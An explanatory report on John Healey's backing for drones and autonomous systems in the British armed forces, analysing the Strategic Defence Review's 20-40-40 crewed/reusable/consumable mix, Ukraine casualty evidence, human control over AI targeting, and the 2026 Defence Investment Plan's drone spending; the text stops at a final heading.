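# John Healey on drones, autonomous systems and the 20-40-40 force mix

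## Who is John Healey, and why does he want more drones?

John Healey is a British Labour politician and, since 20 July 2026, Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister responsible for taxation and public spending. He was Secretary of State for Defence from 5 July 2024 until he resigned on 11 June 2026. Lawless (2026) reported in *Britain sets out a plan for future defense* that he resigned because he thought the government was unwilling to spend enough on the armed forces. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon John Healey MP*, he also held ministerial posts from 2001 to 2010, including one at the Treasury, and ran campaigns for the Trades Union Congress before entering Parliament. As Defence Secretary and as Chancellor, he has backed a large increase in the number of drones and other uncrewed machines in the British armed forces, especially the Army.

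Most of what Healey has said on the subject refers back to the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which the government published on 2 June 2025. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, commissioned it in July 2024 from three outsiders: George Robertson, a Labour peer and former NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist. Six other reviewers assisted them, and 1,700 individuals, parties and organisations sent in more than 8,000 responses. Healey oversaw the process but wrote only a foreword. Robertson, Barrons and Hill (2025), in *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*, describe their work as done with the Ministry of Defence (MOD) rather than imposed on it. Healey later told an Army audience that the reviewers had taken up the Army's core proposals "almost in full", so much of the review's content on the Army came from the Army itself.

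On the day the review was published, Healey told the House of Commons that the government endorsed its vision and accepted all 62 of its recommendations (*Strategic Defence Review oral statement*). The 20-40-40 mix of crewed, reusable and consumable equipment appears in the review's discussion of the Army but not in any numbered recommendation, so that acceptance doesn't directly cover it. The recommendations do include a tenfold increase in the Army's lethality, roughly its power to destroy an enemy, compared with a conventional armoured brigade.

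Healey's argument uses three terms. An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft with nobody aboard. Healey drove one, a ground vehicle, by remote control at the Army's trials base in Warminster. An autonomous system carries out some of its tasks without continuous human control. The Army wants autonomous aircraft to fly alongside its Apache attack helicopters. A high-low mix combines a few expensive, capable platforms with many cheaper ones. The Royal Navy's planned carrier air wing, for example, would include piloted F-35B jets, autonomous aircraft that accompany them, and single-use drones.

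### The case he makes

Healey's case for more drones starts with the war in Ukraine. Healey (2025) called the drone the revolutionary technology of that war in *Defence Secretary RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025 speech*, which he gave on 17 June 2025 to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He said that drones were now killing more people than artillery, that they mattered as much to strategy and tactics as the invention of the machine gun or the tank, and that Russian troops had swapped armoured vehicles for motorbikes to avoid detection. He added that a little over 100 drones had destroyed or damaged more than 50 Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spider Web, a Ukrainian raid on air bases inside Russia earlier that month.

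Drones find targets as well as attack them. Asked about the lethality target in Forces News' *Healey meets 'lads and lasses'*, Healey explained it as seeing the enemy from further away, deciding faster how to attack and hitting harder. The Army is trying to do this through Project ASGARD, which uses a digital network to connect surveillance, including drones, to artillery, missiles and one-way drones, and AI software to help commanders choose among targets. Healey told RUSI that the MOD had developed and bought the first systems in well under a year and had already sent some to Estonia.

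That emphasis on time runs through everything he says. He told the Commons that a lesson from Ukraine is that whoever gets new technology to their forces fastest will have the advantage, and in his foreword to the SDR he wrote that they will win. Grace Cassy, one of the six assisting reviewers, sets out the reasoning most clearly in an article for the foreign policy institute Chatham House. *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) gives 6.5 years as the average time that British defence procurement takes for projects worth more than £20 million, whereas a new drone may be obsolete within months. An army that buys drones the way it buys tanks will therefore receive obsolete drones, however many it orders. This part of Healey's case would hold even if his casualty figures were too high. The reviewers wanted contracts for fast-moving commercial technology signed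 within three months, and at least 10% of the equipment procurement budget spent on novel technologies each year. Healey committed the department to the 10%.

Speed of that sort depends on factories, which is why Healey likes to say that armed forces are only as strong as the industry behind them. He gave his best example in September 2025 at DSEI, a large arms fair in London. Ukrainian engineers had used a piece of drainpipe to help build a small interceptor drone that cost less than a tenth as much as the Russian Shahed attack drones it brought down. Healey (2025), in *Defence Secretary's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, announced that Ukraine would share the design with Britain, which would help develop it and then send thousands back every month. Under this arrangement, called Project Octopus, Ukraine gets interceptors from factories that Russia is not bombing, and Britain gets a design that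 engineers revise as it is used in combat.

Healey also makes an economic argument, calling defence an "engine for growth". He told the Commons Defence Committee's *The work of the Secretary of State for Defence* (2026) hearing that 84% of more than 1,100 major contracts had gone to British-based firms in the previous year. One committee member pressed him on the fact that "British-based" includes the British subsidiaries of foreign companies. He has since taken this argument to the Treasury. Smout and Piper (2026), in *UK's Healey puts defense in focus for reindustrialization push*, reported that he was making defence central to industrial renewal that September. A month later the Budget set aside £400 million for Army drones, according to Browning (2026), in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment*. The security and jobs arguments can favour different purchases, because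 the cheapest or quickest drone may be foreign, and Healey conceded to the committee that Britain cannot always buy British.

### What he would keep and what he would give up

Healey wants to add drones without replacing tanks. He usually says that drones, AI and autonomy should "complement" the "heavy metal" of tanks and artillery, and his Commons statement took the same approach to each service. The Navy would get autonomous vessels as well as new submarines and warships, and the Royal Air Force would get autonomous fighters as well as crewed jets. The Army would keep its armour and guns and add drones to them. He also wanted more soldiers, with at least 76,000 full-time in the next Parliament.

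The reviewers, Robertson, Barrons and Hill, agreed. They argue that armour becomes more necessary, rather than obsolete, when cheap drones can find and attack anyone in the open, because it protects the people who still have to take and hold ground. The cheap weapons at the low end of the mix serve a different purpose. In large numbers they can exhaust an opponent's expensive defences, and a commander can accept losing them.

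Healey sounded more impatient in October 2025, when he gave a lecture at Mansion House in the City of London. In *Defence Secretary John Healey MP Mansion House Defence and Security Lecture 2025*, Healey (2025) said that Britain could not be "sentimental" about traditional equipment and that modernising the forces would not be enough. But between those two remarks he repeated that drones, AI and autonomy should complement the heavy metal. Adding drones without cutting traditional equipment is harder when money is short, and the reviewers warned of difficult decisions and a switch in spending to new priorities.

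His record offers one concrete test of what he would cut. On 20 November 2024, months before the review appeared, Healey (2024), in *Update on Defence capabilities*, announced that six "outdated" capabilities would leave service:

- HMS Northumberland, a frigate with structural damage that made repair uneconomical
- 46 Watchkeeper drones, which the Army used for surveillance
- the landing ships HMS Albion and HMS Bulwark, which cost £9 million a year to keep on the books
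- 14 Chinook helicopters, some more than 35 years old
- two Wave class tankers, neither of which had been to sea for years
- 17 Puma helicopters, some with more than 50 years of flying behind them

He expected to save £150 million over two years and up to £500 million over five, all of which would stay in the defence budget. The service chiefs supported the cuts.

Healey retired Watchkeeper, a drone, because it was 14 years old and technology had overtaken it. He evidently does not think uncrewed equipment is worth keeping for its own sake, which fits his argument about speed. The rest of the list is weaker evidence that he is willing to choose, because it contains no tanks or artillery and several of the ships were already doing little. Even so, Ian Roome, a member of the Defence Committee, told him in January 2026 that retiring the Puma had left the forces without a medium-lift helicopter.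 Healey replied that the Puma, Watchkeeper and landing ship decisions were "long overdue".

At the same hearing he said of Ajax, the Army's troubled new armoured vehicle, that the government must "back it or scrap it". Scrapping it would have been a much larger cut to heavy equipment, but his stated concern was the safety of the soldiers inside and the information officials had withheld from ministers. He did not suggest that drones could do Ajax's job instead.

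### How good is the evidence from Ukraine?

Healey's claim about drone casualties is probably broadly right but imprecise in its numbers. He told RUSI in June 2025 that drones were killing more people than artillery, then said in his Mansion House lecture in October that they caused 80% of casualties. The two statements measure different things, since casualties include the wounded, and he named no source for either. In the SDR, the claim appears in his signed foreword, so it is his own rather than the reviewers'.

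Other estimates from 2025 are broadly consistent with Healey's figure. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides, and Ukrainian commanders told the paper that the share reached 80% in some battles. Both figures come from a party to the war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), estimated that small battlefield drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Their estimate covers equipment rather than people, so it cannot confirm the 80%. They also have some connection to the British debate, as both sat on the expert panels that tested the SDR's ideas. But they did long fieldwork in Ukraine, and their estimate makes it hard to dismiss Healey's as a politician's exaggeration.

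Healey's figure of "more than 50" bombers for Spider Web was higher than Ukraine's own claim. Its security service claimed 41 aircraft, including early-warning planes as well as bombers, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about ten destroyed. The economic lesson still holds, because ten bombers that Russia no longer builds are worth far more than 117 small drones. James Cartlidge, the Conservative shadow defence secretary and a harsh critic of the review's funding, also cited the raid as a demonstration of how profoundly war had changed, in a debate recorded in Hansard (2025). The lesson for the Army is less clear, because Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones to within a short flight of parked aircraft, whereas an armoured brigade on the move has its own jammers and air defences.

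Casualty counts cannot settle the comparison with the machine gun and the tank. The reviewers wrote in one chapter that emerging technologies are changing warfare more profoundly than at any time in history, and in another that land warfare "remains dominated by firepower and manoeuvre". Both may be true. History favours the moderate version of Healey's view, since armies that adopted the machine gun and the tank kept their artillery and learned to use all three together.

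A more serious objection is that Ukraine's experience may not apply to Britain. Ukraine turned to small drones on a huge scale partly because it was short of shells, especially when American aid stalled in the winter of 2023 to 2024. A well-supplied army might have fired more artillery and flown fewer drones. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and small drones can be grounded by wind, fog and cold that would not stop a howitzer from firing. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Britain also expects to fight a major power only alongside NATO allies, who would bring air power, which neither side has been able to use freely over Ukraine.

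Most of these objections have decent answers. Shell shortages cannot be the whole explanation, because the drones' share was still very high in the estimates above, which date from early 2025, after American deliveries had resumed. The failure rate matters less when each drone is cheap. Even if four out of five miss, all five together may cost less than one guided missile. Both sides have also found ways around jamming, including drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link. The reviewers also asked the Army to keep pace with electromagnetic warfare and to buy counter-drone systems along with the drones.

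The objection is strong against anyone who would give up artillery for drones, but Healey would not. The Commons statement that promised to double spending on autonomous systems also promised £6 billion for munitions, with six new factories. In a Westminster Hall debate (Hansard, *Use of Drones in Defence*), a backbencher said that drones would not make infantry, artillery, ships or aircraft obsolete. Ukraine's experience cannot show how many drones a British force should have for each tank or gun, because the right proportion depends on the shells, aircraft and allies available, and Britain differs from Ukraine in all three.

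### AI and human control

Healey has said a lot about AI, mostly about its pace. In May 2025, before the review came out, he gave an interview for The Guardian's *AI to play increasing role in UK armed forces, defence secretary says* (2025). At Mansion House, he predicted that AI, quantum technology and autonomy would change war faster than at any point in history. In his four main speeches on the review and its aftermath, he did not say how much control a person must keep over the use of force.

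In June 2025 Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister under Healey, told the Commons that compliance with international humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as Britain came to use more AI-enabled weapons (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). When a Labour MP quoted the SDR's warning that Britain's competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards, Pollard replied that everything Britain did would comply with that law. He added in a written answer in February 2026 that AI in targeting did not reduce the need for robust human judgement (Pollard, *Defence*, 2026). His firmest statement came that April, when he ruled out developing or using autonomous capabilities that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" (Pollard, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

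The phrase comes from a 2022 policy and could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person sets the area, time and type of target beforehand. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Financial Times report by Charles Clover which shows that the difference had become a pressing issue by the last days of Healey's tenure. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, who had succeeded Pollard as armed forces minister, said that there must always be a human in the loop, but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions for themselves in exceptional circumstances.

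Academic critics had anticipated this. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* questions the reviewers' confidence that autonomy brings greater accuracy, and cites legal scholars who think that prioritising speed leaves little room for human judgement or restraint. Jamming makes the problem harder, because a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can finish its attack only if it can recognise the target by itself, and not every drone can use a cable instead of radio. The more Britain relies on radio-controlled drones against an enemy who jams well, the stronger the military case will be for letting some of them strike without human approval.

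## What does 20-40-40 mean, and do the numbers work?

The 20-40-40 mix comes from one sentence in chapter 7.3 of the SDR, which deals with land forces. The UK Government's published text describes the mix as "likely to be necessary", which is a forecast rather than an instruction. It would be 20% crewed platforms, which would control the 40% that are reusable, such as drones that survive repeated missions, and 40% consumables (rockets, shells, missiles and one-way drones). The ratio is not among the chapter's numbered recommendations, 41 to 45, so Forces News' *What is 20-40-40?* was wrong to call it a core recommendation.

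Army Technology (2025) pointed out that the reviewers gave no equivalent figures for the Navy or the Air Force. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP who served in the infantry, complained in the drones debate recorded in Hansard that a single sub-paragraph "does not really cut it" for a change that would restructure the whole Army.

Healey does not appear to have used the 20-40-40 figure himself. It is absent from his Commons statement on the review, his Forces News interview at Warminster, and his speech to RUSI on 17 June 2025, which he gave a few hours after the head of the Army had explained the figure to the same conference. He did adopt the tenfold target. He told MPs that the Army must become "10 times more lethal", according to the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*. That commits him to a result, which the Army could in principle reach with a different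 mix.

### Shares of what?

The ratio's main advocate is General Sir Roly Walker, Chief of the General Staff and professional head of the Army. Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, described a force in three layers. Crewed, survivable platforms such as tanks and attack helicopters are at the centre. Around them are attritable platforms, uncrewed machines that "fly, float and drive", carry extra sensors and launch extra munitions. The Army would prefer to keep these machines, but loses no crew when they are destroyed. The outer layer is consumable and includes one-way effectors, which are cheaper still and can be used only once.

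Walker wants 20% of lethality to come from the crewed layer and 40% from each of the other two. He defines lethality as the ability to project destructive force over an enemy while staying protected and keeping up the effort. He denied wanting to cut the crewed fleet to a fifth of its planned size.

Later descriptions differ on what the percentages measure. In the British Army's *International Armoured Vehicle Conference 2026* (2026), Walker spoke of shares of the "ability to kill", which leaves out protection and endurance. A British Army article about a demonstration on Salisbury Plain describes them as shares of fighting power, and Forces News' *What 20-40-40 means and how it will transform Army's combat effectiveness* describes them as shares of combat capability. Fiorenza (2025), in *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation*, called 20-40-40 a "mix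 of platforms", which suggests a count of machines.

The 20-40-40 mix produces different armies depending on whether the percentages count machines or measure lethality. If they count machines, a force with 100 tanks needs 200 reusable drones or ground robots, two for each tank crew to control. If they measure lethality, and one drone is a tenth as lethal as a tank, the same force needs 2,000. If the percentages count machines, an army that could not afford to grow might also meet them by scrapping four-fifths of its crewed vehicles, which Walker ruled out.

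The SDR's 20-40-40 mix cannot be a literal count of objects, because its consumables include shells. By that count, a force with 100 tanks would have 200 consumables, or two rounds per tank. The reviewers may have meant shares of spending, or of combat output as Walker does, but they did not specify.

The two versions also treat ammunition differently. Walker said that nearly 100% of the Army's lethality today comes from crewed platforms, so he must be counting shells as part of the guns that fire them. The SDR lists shells as consumables. An artillery regiment therefore already has a large consumable share under the SDR's version but almost none under Walker's. Anyone checking whether the Army has reached 20-40-40 must first choose which version to use.

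### What the percentages require

Walker also proposed spending half the money on the crewed 20% and half on the remaining 80%. In 2025, he said, nearly the whole equipment budget was going on crewed platforms. In *Chief of the General Staff*, Walker (2026) applied the split to annual capital expenditure and said the shift had begun and must be "unmistakable" by 2030.

The following calculations are this report's, not Walker's or the reviewers', and only work out what his percentages imply. If the crewed layer produces 20% of the lethality with half the money, and the uncrewed layers produce 80% with the other half, the uncrewed layers must produce four times as much lethality per pound. Walker also assumes that crewed platforms supply practically all of today's lethality. If their output stays the same and becomes 20% of the total, total lethality must rise to about five times today's level.

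| Total lethality compared with today | Crewed output at 20% | Uncrewed output at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Walker's aim for 2027) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 times (his aim for 2030) | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 times | 1 | 4 |
| 10 times (the SDR's target) | 2 | 8 |

A tenfold rise in lethality would therefore fit 20-40-40 only if the crewed force doubled its own lethality. If tanks and helicopters stayed as lethal as they are now and drones supplied the whole increase, the crewed share would fall to 10%. The Army's nearer target, a tripling, is too small a rise to produce 20-40-40 unless crewed platforms lose two-fifths of their present lethality. If their lethality stayed the same, crewed platforms would supply about one-third of the Army's total and uncrewed systems two-thirds. Walker gave no date for reaching the mix, and 2030 looks too early.

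He also said he wanted each crewed platform to be "five times more lethal, survivable and sustainable". Taken literally, that would raise crewed output to 5 and the total to 25, far beyond anything the Army has promised. The remark makes more sense if he was crediting each tank with the effect of the drones around it, because the fivefold gain would then belong to the whole system and the tank itself would not need to improve.

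On an unchanged budget, a tenfold rise would require the crewed layer to produce twice today's output from half of today's money. The uncrewed layers would have to produce eight times today's total from the other half, or 16 times as much per pound as crewed platforms yield now. A growing budget would ease both demands, as would the tanks and helicopters the Army has already paid for, but the plan still depends on uncrewed weapons being much better value than what the Army buys today.

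### The helicopters and the tank

Walker supports that with an example. A pair of Apache attack helicopters carries enough weapons to destroy 16 targets, or 16 "stowed kills", and can attack from 16 km away. Two more Apaches would raise that to 32 kills from the same distance. For the price of the extra pair, he said, the Army could instead add attritable "mule" drones and one-way effectors and get more than 200 kills from over 50 km.

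On these figures, the extra helicopters add 16 kills and the drones add at least 184, a ratio of more than 11 to one. Walker's budget split requires a ratio of only four to one, so the drones could fall almost two-thirds short of his estimate and still justify the split, if kills are a fair proxy for lethality.

That margin shrinks when weapons miss. In *Measuring Lethality*, a RUSI paper on how an army might measure its power to destroy, Reynolds and Watling (2026) imagine an Apache with eight missiles, each with an arbitrary 75% chance of a kill. It would destroy six targets on average, so the extra pair would add 12 kills, not 16. Walker did not say whether his 200 already allows for misses. If it is a count of weapons, about one drone in 15 must destroy a target to match the extra helicopters, and about one in four to give the four-to-one advantage.

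Small first-person-view drones in Ukraine might well destroy more than one truck or gun for every 15 used. A success rate of one in four is much harder to achieve when most drones never reach their targets, and tanks are harder still to destroy. Reynolds and Watling describe cases where it takes 45 to 60 such drones to knock out a tank. At that rate, 184 drones would destroy three or four tanks, while the 16 missiles would destroy 12. This comparison is harsh on Walker's proposal, because an effector that flies 50 km would normally carry a larger warhead, but it shows how much the answer depends on the target.

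His example also leaves out the people and sensors needed to find a target 50 km away, the effect of jamming, and the crews who prepare and control the drones. European Security & Defence's *The SDR and the British Army* (2025) points out that uncrewed systems often need large ground teams, which can leave an army with less mass than a conventional force. A British company, Arondite, is building software that lets one person direct many machines, which would reduce the problem.

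A helicopter that survives a mission can rearm and fly again, whereas a one-way effector can be used only once. Over ten missions, the two extra Apaches could add 160 stowed kills for the price of more missiles, close to the 184 from a single purchase of drones. But they would have to survive all ten missions. Attacking from 50 km instead of 16 km should help any helicopter survive, so Walker's greater range may be worth as much as his larger number of kills.

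His other example is a £20 million tank and its four experienced crew, lost to a £1,000 drone whose operator has had a few days' training. The tank costs 20,000 times as much as the drone. If the attack takes 45 to 60 drones, they cost £45,000 to £60,000 in total, and the tank still costs between 330 and 450 times as much.

Drones are not necessarily the best way to kill tanks. Reynolds and Watling note that each first-person-view drone team needs three or four people and that an attack may last hours. One soldier with a guided anti-tank missile could do the same job in about 30 seconds. But an army that fires those missiles at every vehicle and bunker will use them faster than factories can replace them. That is a good argument for buying both and saving the missiles for the targets that need them.

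A price comparison also leaves out what the tank was there to do. Walker accepts this, saying that land forces will need protected, armed vehicles for as long as they have to seize and hold ground. He compared sending troops forward without such vehicles to sending them without helmets or rifles.

### Ten times what?

Recommendation 42 of the SDR sets the tenfold target against a conventional armoured brigade, but does not specify the brigade's equipment, its enemy or the length of the fight. Walker's targets are measured against the Army as it was in 2024. Three times the Army of 2024 cannot be compared directly with ten times a model brigade, and neither the MOD nor the Army has published a way to convert between them.

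Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, noticed the problem within weeks. In *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* (2025), he asked what a factor of ten meant, when the Army was supposed to reach it and how it related to Walker's earlier targets. Walker has since given 2035 as the date.

MPs also learned little from their questions. Asked in June 2025 how the MOD would measure success, Eagle (2025), the procurement minister, replied that the ultimate test was the ability to deter, fight and win, and that the department already tracked combat power with internal models and classified simulations. In July an MP asked for each measure's baseline and target, and Pollard (2025) simply referred the MP to Eagle's answer.

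Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for withholding the results. Reynolds and Watling did not calculate any themselves, because the necessary data on weapons and enemy armour are classified or commercially sensitive. But secrecy is a weaker excuse for not describing the brigade, the opponent and the length of the battle in general terms.

The two researchers also think that a single score for lethality is dangerous. They define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties, so it depends on the enemy as well as on the Army's own weapons. In place of one score they propose four measures:

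- overmatch, or how many British systems can beat or seriously threaten the enemy systems they are meant to fight
- potential, the most a unit could destroy with its weapons in a given action
- endurance, how long it can keep fighting before it needs relief
- efficiency, the damage it does for the money and industrial effort spent

In one of their examples, an upgrade makes a tank heavier by adding armour and firepower, but planners save money by leaving out a stronger engine. The tank scores higher for lethality but is useless in battle.

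Walker's progress report of June 2026 has a similar weakness. He said that a corps headquarters, which directs several divisions and had once dealt with 24 targets a day, could now handle ten times as many with AI software. He said the only limit was the munitions available to fire. Reynolds and Watling worry about that limit, because better targeting helps an army use its weapons more effectively but cannot make up for a shortage of them. They warn that the Army might pay for the networks and neglect the rest of 20-40-40. Lethality would then rise for a while and fall as old equipment wore out. Richard Barrons, who wrote the SDR with two others, lent that warning some support in Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, where he backed the mix but said that the Army had money for roughly the first 20%.

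Reynolds and Watling still regard both the tripling and the tenfold increase as valid general aspirations, but they would rather ask whether the British force can defeat the Russian forces it would face under NATO's plans. Defeating those forces is the better target, because a tenfold improvement might be more than Britain needs or too little. They expect the Army's Land Battle Metrics programme to help answer the question, but they also expect officials to weaken any measure that exposes the gap between what ministers promise and what they fund.

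### Does the ratio need to be fixed?

Reynolds and Watling call Walker's exact ratios "arguably a hypothesis". Their best evidence for mixing weapons also shows why fixed shares are hard to defend. In September 2025 one of them observed a Ukrainian operation against three hardened targets. It took six guided rockets to destroy each one. Only about 30% of rockets would have got through Russian air defences, so the Ukrainians would have had to fire 60 to land the 18 they needed. Instead, they first sent 118 drones to suppress the defences and then fired 18 rockets, all of which hit.

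At the prices the researchers give, the drones cost about $295,000 and the rockets between $1.4 million and $2.7 million. Using sixty rockets instead would have cost between $4.8 million and $9 million, roughly three times as much as the combination. The drones made up 87% of the weapons and 10 to 17% of the cost. They were too light to have done much damage to the targets, yet most of the rockets would have failed without them. When weapons depend on one another like this, any division of the kills between layers is arbitrary. The 20-40-40 ratio is therefore more useful as a rough guide for buyers than as a measure of how an army fights.

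Nicholas Drummond, who writes on land warfare, criticises the plan from the opposite side. In *From a Vision to a Pathway*, Drummond (2026) objects that the government's investment plan treats cheap, massed autonomous systems as a substitute for "legacy mass", the traditional heavy force. In his view, drones have raised the price of mass without removing the need for it. Walker would agree with much of this. He told the armoured vehicle conference that fighting vehicles would remain central to the Army, because most soldiers will drive into battle and Russia would bring armoured vehicles in great numbers. Drummond's criticism applies more to Walker's budget than to his stated aims. The crewed share of equipment spending would fall from nearly 100% to 50%, so tanks and helicopters will get less money unless the total grows a great deal.

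The best argument for accepting that is the "survivability paradox", which Wavell Room's *The British Army's 20:40:40 Solution to the 'Survivability Paradox'* (2026) discusses. An army with few vehicles concentrates its power in them, so it has to protect each one better. That makes them more expensive, and the army ends up with even fewer. Britain cannot solve this by building as many as Russia, which Wavell Room estimates produced about 1,500 tanks and 3,000 other armoured vehicles in 2024. Uncrewed machines offer a solution because the Army can give them less protection. This is a convincing reason to move towards more uncrewed equipment, but it would support a 30-35-35 mix just as well.

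Walker called his proposal a hypothesis in 2025. He said he wanted to test it with a prototype on Exercise Steadfast Defender 27, a NATO exercise planned for 2027, but he did not say what result would count against it. A useful test would compare two Apaches with drones to four without, facing the same defended targets and the same jamming. It would count the drones lost, the people needed to run them and the time needed to prepare a second attack. It still would not show how well the mix works once an enemy adapts. Walker said that in Ukraine, the Ukrainians may win a first encounter with new tactics, but the Russians have found a countermeasure by the third.

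The Army is moving ahead before the result is known. Early in 2026, Walker called for a "really aggressive pivot" to 20-40-40, arguing that the Army should prepare as if it knew it would fight a large war in 2027. That is sensible for small drones, because a bad purchase costs little and soldiers learn from using it. It is riskier for the attritable layer, which he wants to expand fastest and expects to be "pretty expensive".

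## How much money has been committed, and is it enough?

The government has committed a little over £5 billion to uncrewed systems for the four financial years to March 2030, roughly a fifth of it for the Army. Ministers have announced overlapping parts of this money three times, so adding the announced sums together would count some of it more than once. Healey's quarrel with the Treasury was over the defence budget as a whole, which is much larger.

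### The promises of June 2025

On 2 June 2025, the day the SDR appeared, the MOD promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament, double its earlier plans. More than £2 billion of this is new money, according to the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The £5 billion in the title combines this £4 billion with nearly £1 billion for directed energy weapons. These are chiefly lasers, which can defend against drones. The Navy will fit one of them, DragonFire, to its destroyers.

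Healey's other promises that summer were smaller. He announced over £100 million for swarms of drones to work with ground forces, which is probably included in the £4 billion. The digital targeting web, a planned network linking sensors, commanders and weapons, was to get £1 billion. UK Defence Innovation, which funds new military technology, was to get £400 million. That is a yearly minimum, according to *Budget 2025 what it means for defence*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the 2025 Budget did not add to it.

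When MPs asked for a breakdown of the £4 billion, ministers declined to give one by year or by capability. This meant nobody outside government could tell how much the Army would get, or check afterwards whether the MOD had spent the money. The detail had to wait for the Defence Investment Plan (DIP), which would set out funding for the review.

### A late plan and a resignation

Healey had promised the DIP for autumn 2025, but the government published it on 30 June 2026, nearly three weeks after he resigned. AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026) attributes the repeated delays to arguments between military leaders and Treasury officials over cost. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the armed forces faced a £28 billion shortfall over four years. That would be a little over 9% of the four-year budget the government later set. No published accounts support the £28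 billion figure, so outsiders cannot tell which programmes it covered.

The delay was particularly bad for drones, because their designs become outdated quickly and companies are reluctant to build production lines without knowing what orders will come.

As Defence Secretary, Healey publicly said he was "100% confident" that funding would rise as promised, as reported in Press Association's *Healey insists defence funding will rise to 3% target*. On 27 January 2026, he assured the Defence Committee that the SDR had been affordable when it was published. But on 11 June, he wrote to Starmer that "the Treasury has been unwilling" to commit the resources the country needed, as quoted in The Spectator's *John Healey U-turns on defence spending* (2026).

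In his letter, he objected to both the size and the timing of the settlement. The defence publication Janes quotes him as saying that defence spending would be 2.6% of GDP in 2027 under existing plans and would rise to only 2.68% in 2030. He wanted 3% by then. He also called the extra money "backloaded", because most of it would come late, while the pressure to prepare for war was greatest in the first two years.

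The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Healey told the committee that the review had been affordable in June 2025, and the armed forces have taken on more since then, including a naval mission in the Strait of Hormuz and preparations for a possible deployment to Ukraine after a ceasefire. But the review's plans always depended on defence spending rising to 3% of GDP, and the Treasury had never funded that rise. Healey's assurance in January was more confident than this justified, especially as newspapers had already reported a £28 billion gap.

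Starmer replaced Healey with Dan Jarvis and kept the existing policy of reaching 3% in the next Parliament. When he launched the Defence Investment Plan, Starmer called its drone spending a "game-changing investment". Jarvis told the Commons in *Defence Investment Plan* that he could support the plan because it now contained £1.5 billion more than when he took over, and because he had moved a further £1 billion within it towards modern warfare.

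These changes hardly addressed Healey's concern about the size of the budget. The extra £1.5 billion is 0.5% of the four-year total, and the plan's figure of 2.7% of GDP by the end of the decade is just 2.68% rounded up.

Healey's complaint about timing is harder to reconcile with the published figures. A campaign article, *Budget confirms that huge rises in military spending are damaging action*, lists the MOD budgets set in 2025 as £65.5 billion for 2026-27, then £71 billion and £73.5 billion for the next two years. The DIP raised these to £68.3 billion, £73.8 billion and £76.5 billion, so the increases are almost level at £2.8 billion, £2.8 billion and £3 billion. Either Jarvis got some of the money brought forward, or Healey was measuring from a different baseline.

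### What the plan gives to drones

The Defence Investment Plan covers April 2026 to March 2030 and totals £297.7 billion, £15 billion more than under the previous spending review. Jarvis told MPs that most of the £15 billion was for day-to-day costs such as training and keeping ships and aircraft available, so very little of the increase can have gone on drones. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, put the rise at an average of £3.8 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP, in its *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026).

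Jarvis described the "over £5 billion" for autonomy as Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Government, 2026) gives prices for most of it, so the spending can be broken down by service.

| Service | Main items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Hybrid fleet (£1.3bn), mine hunting (£1.1bn), carrier air wing (almost £250m), seabed warfare (£230m) | £2.9bn |
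| Army | Cheap expendable drones and weapons (£400m), surveillance drones (£310m), armed drones for Apaches (£220m), ground vehicles (£150m) | £1.1bn |
| RAF | Autonomous jets (£300m) | £0.3bn |
| Shared | Uncrewed Systems Centre (£310m), one-way attack drones (£210m), air-launched drones and payloads (£50m) | £0.6bn |

These items come to about £4.8 billion. The rest presumably pays for unpriced items, such as a new Uncrewed Systems Taskforce and drone trials at the Army's training area in Canada. The Navy gets about 60% of the £4.8 billion. More than a third of the Navy's share is for hunting mines, which is useful but has little to do with the drones that changed the war in Ukraine. The Army shares the £400 million in its row with the Commando Force and special forces.

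The increase from £4 billion to £5 billion is hard to interpret because the two sums cover different periods. The earlier sum was for this Parliament, which must end by the summer of 2029, whereas the DIP runs to March 2030. If the MOD had meant to spend the £4 billion evenly over four or five years, between £2.4 billion and £3 billion of it would have fallen within the DIP's period. On that assumption, ministers had already announced about half of the DIP's total of at least £5 billion in 2025. Yearly spending would still rise, from £0.8–1 billion to £1.25 billion.

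The digital targeting web, another of the June 2025 promises, now has £1.8 billion. UK Defence Innovation has £1.6 billion over four years, which is the same £400 million a year as promised then and will buy less as prices rise. The DIP lists £490 million for directed energy weapons, about half the original figure, although some of the difference may be money spent before April 2026.

To pay for the change, the MOD will also retire the Army's Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters early, starting in 2027, along with the oldest Chinooks. It lists the new armed and surveillance drones among the replacements. This goes further than the cuts Healey announced in 2024, because uncrewed aircraft will take over some of the work of crewed aircraft that the Army could have kept flying.

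### How far this is from Walker's split

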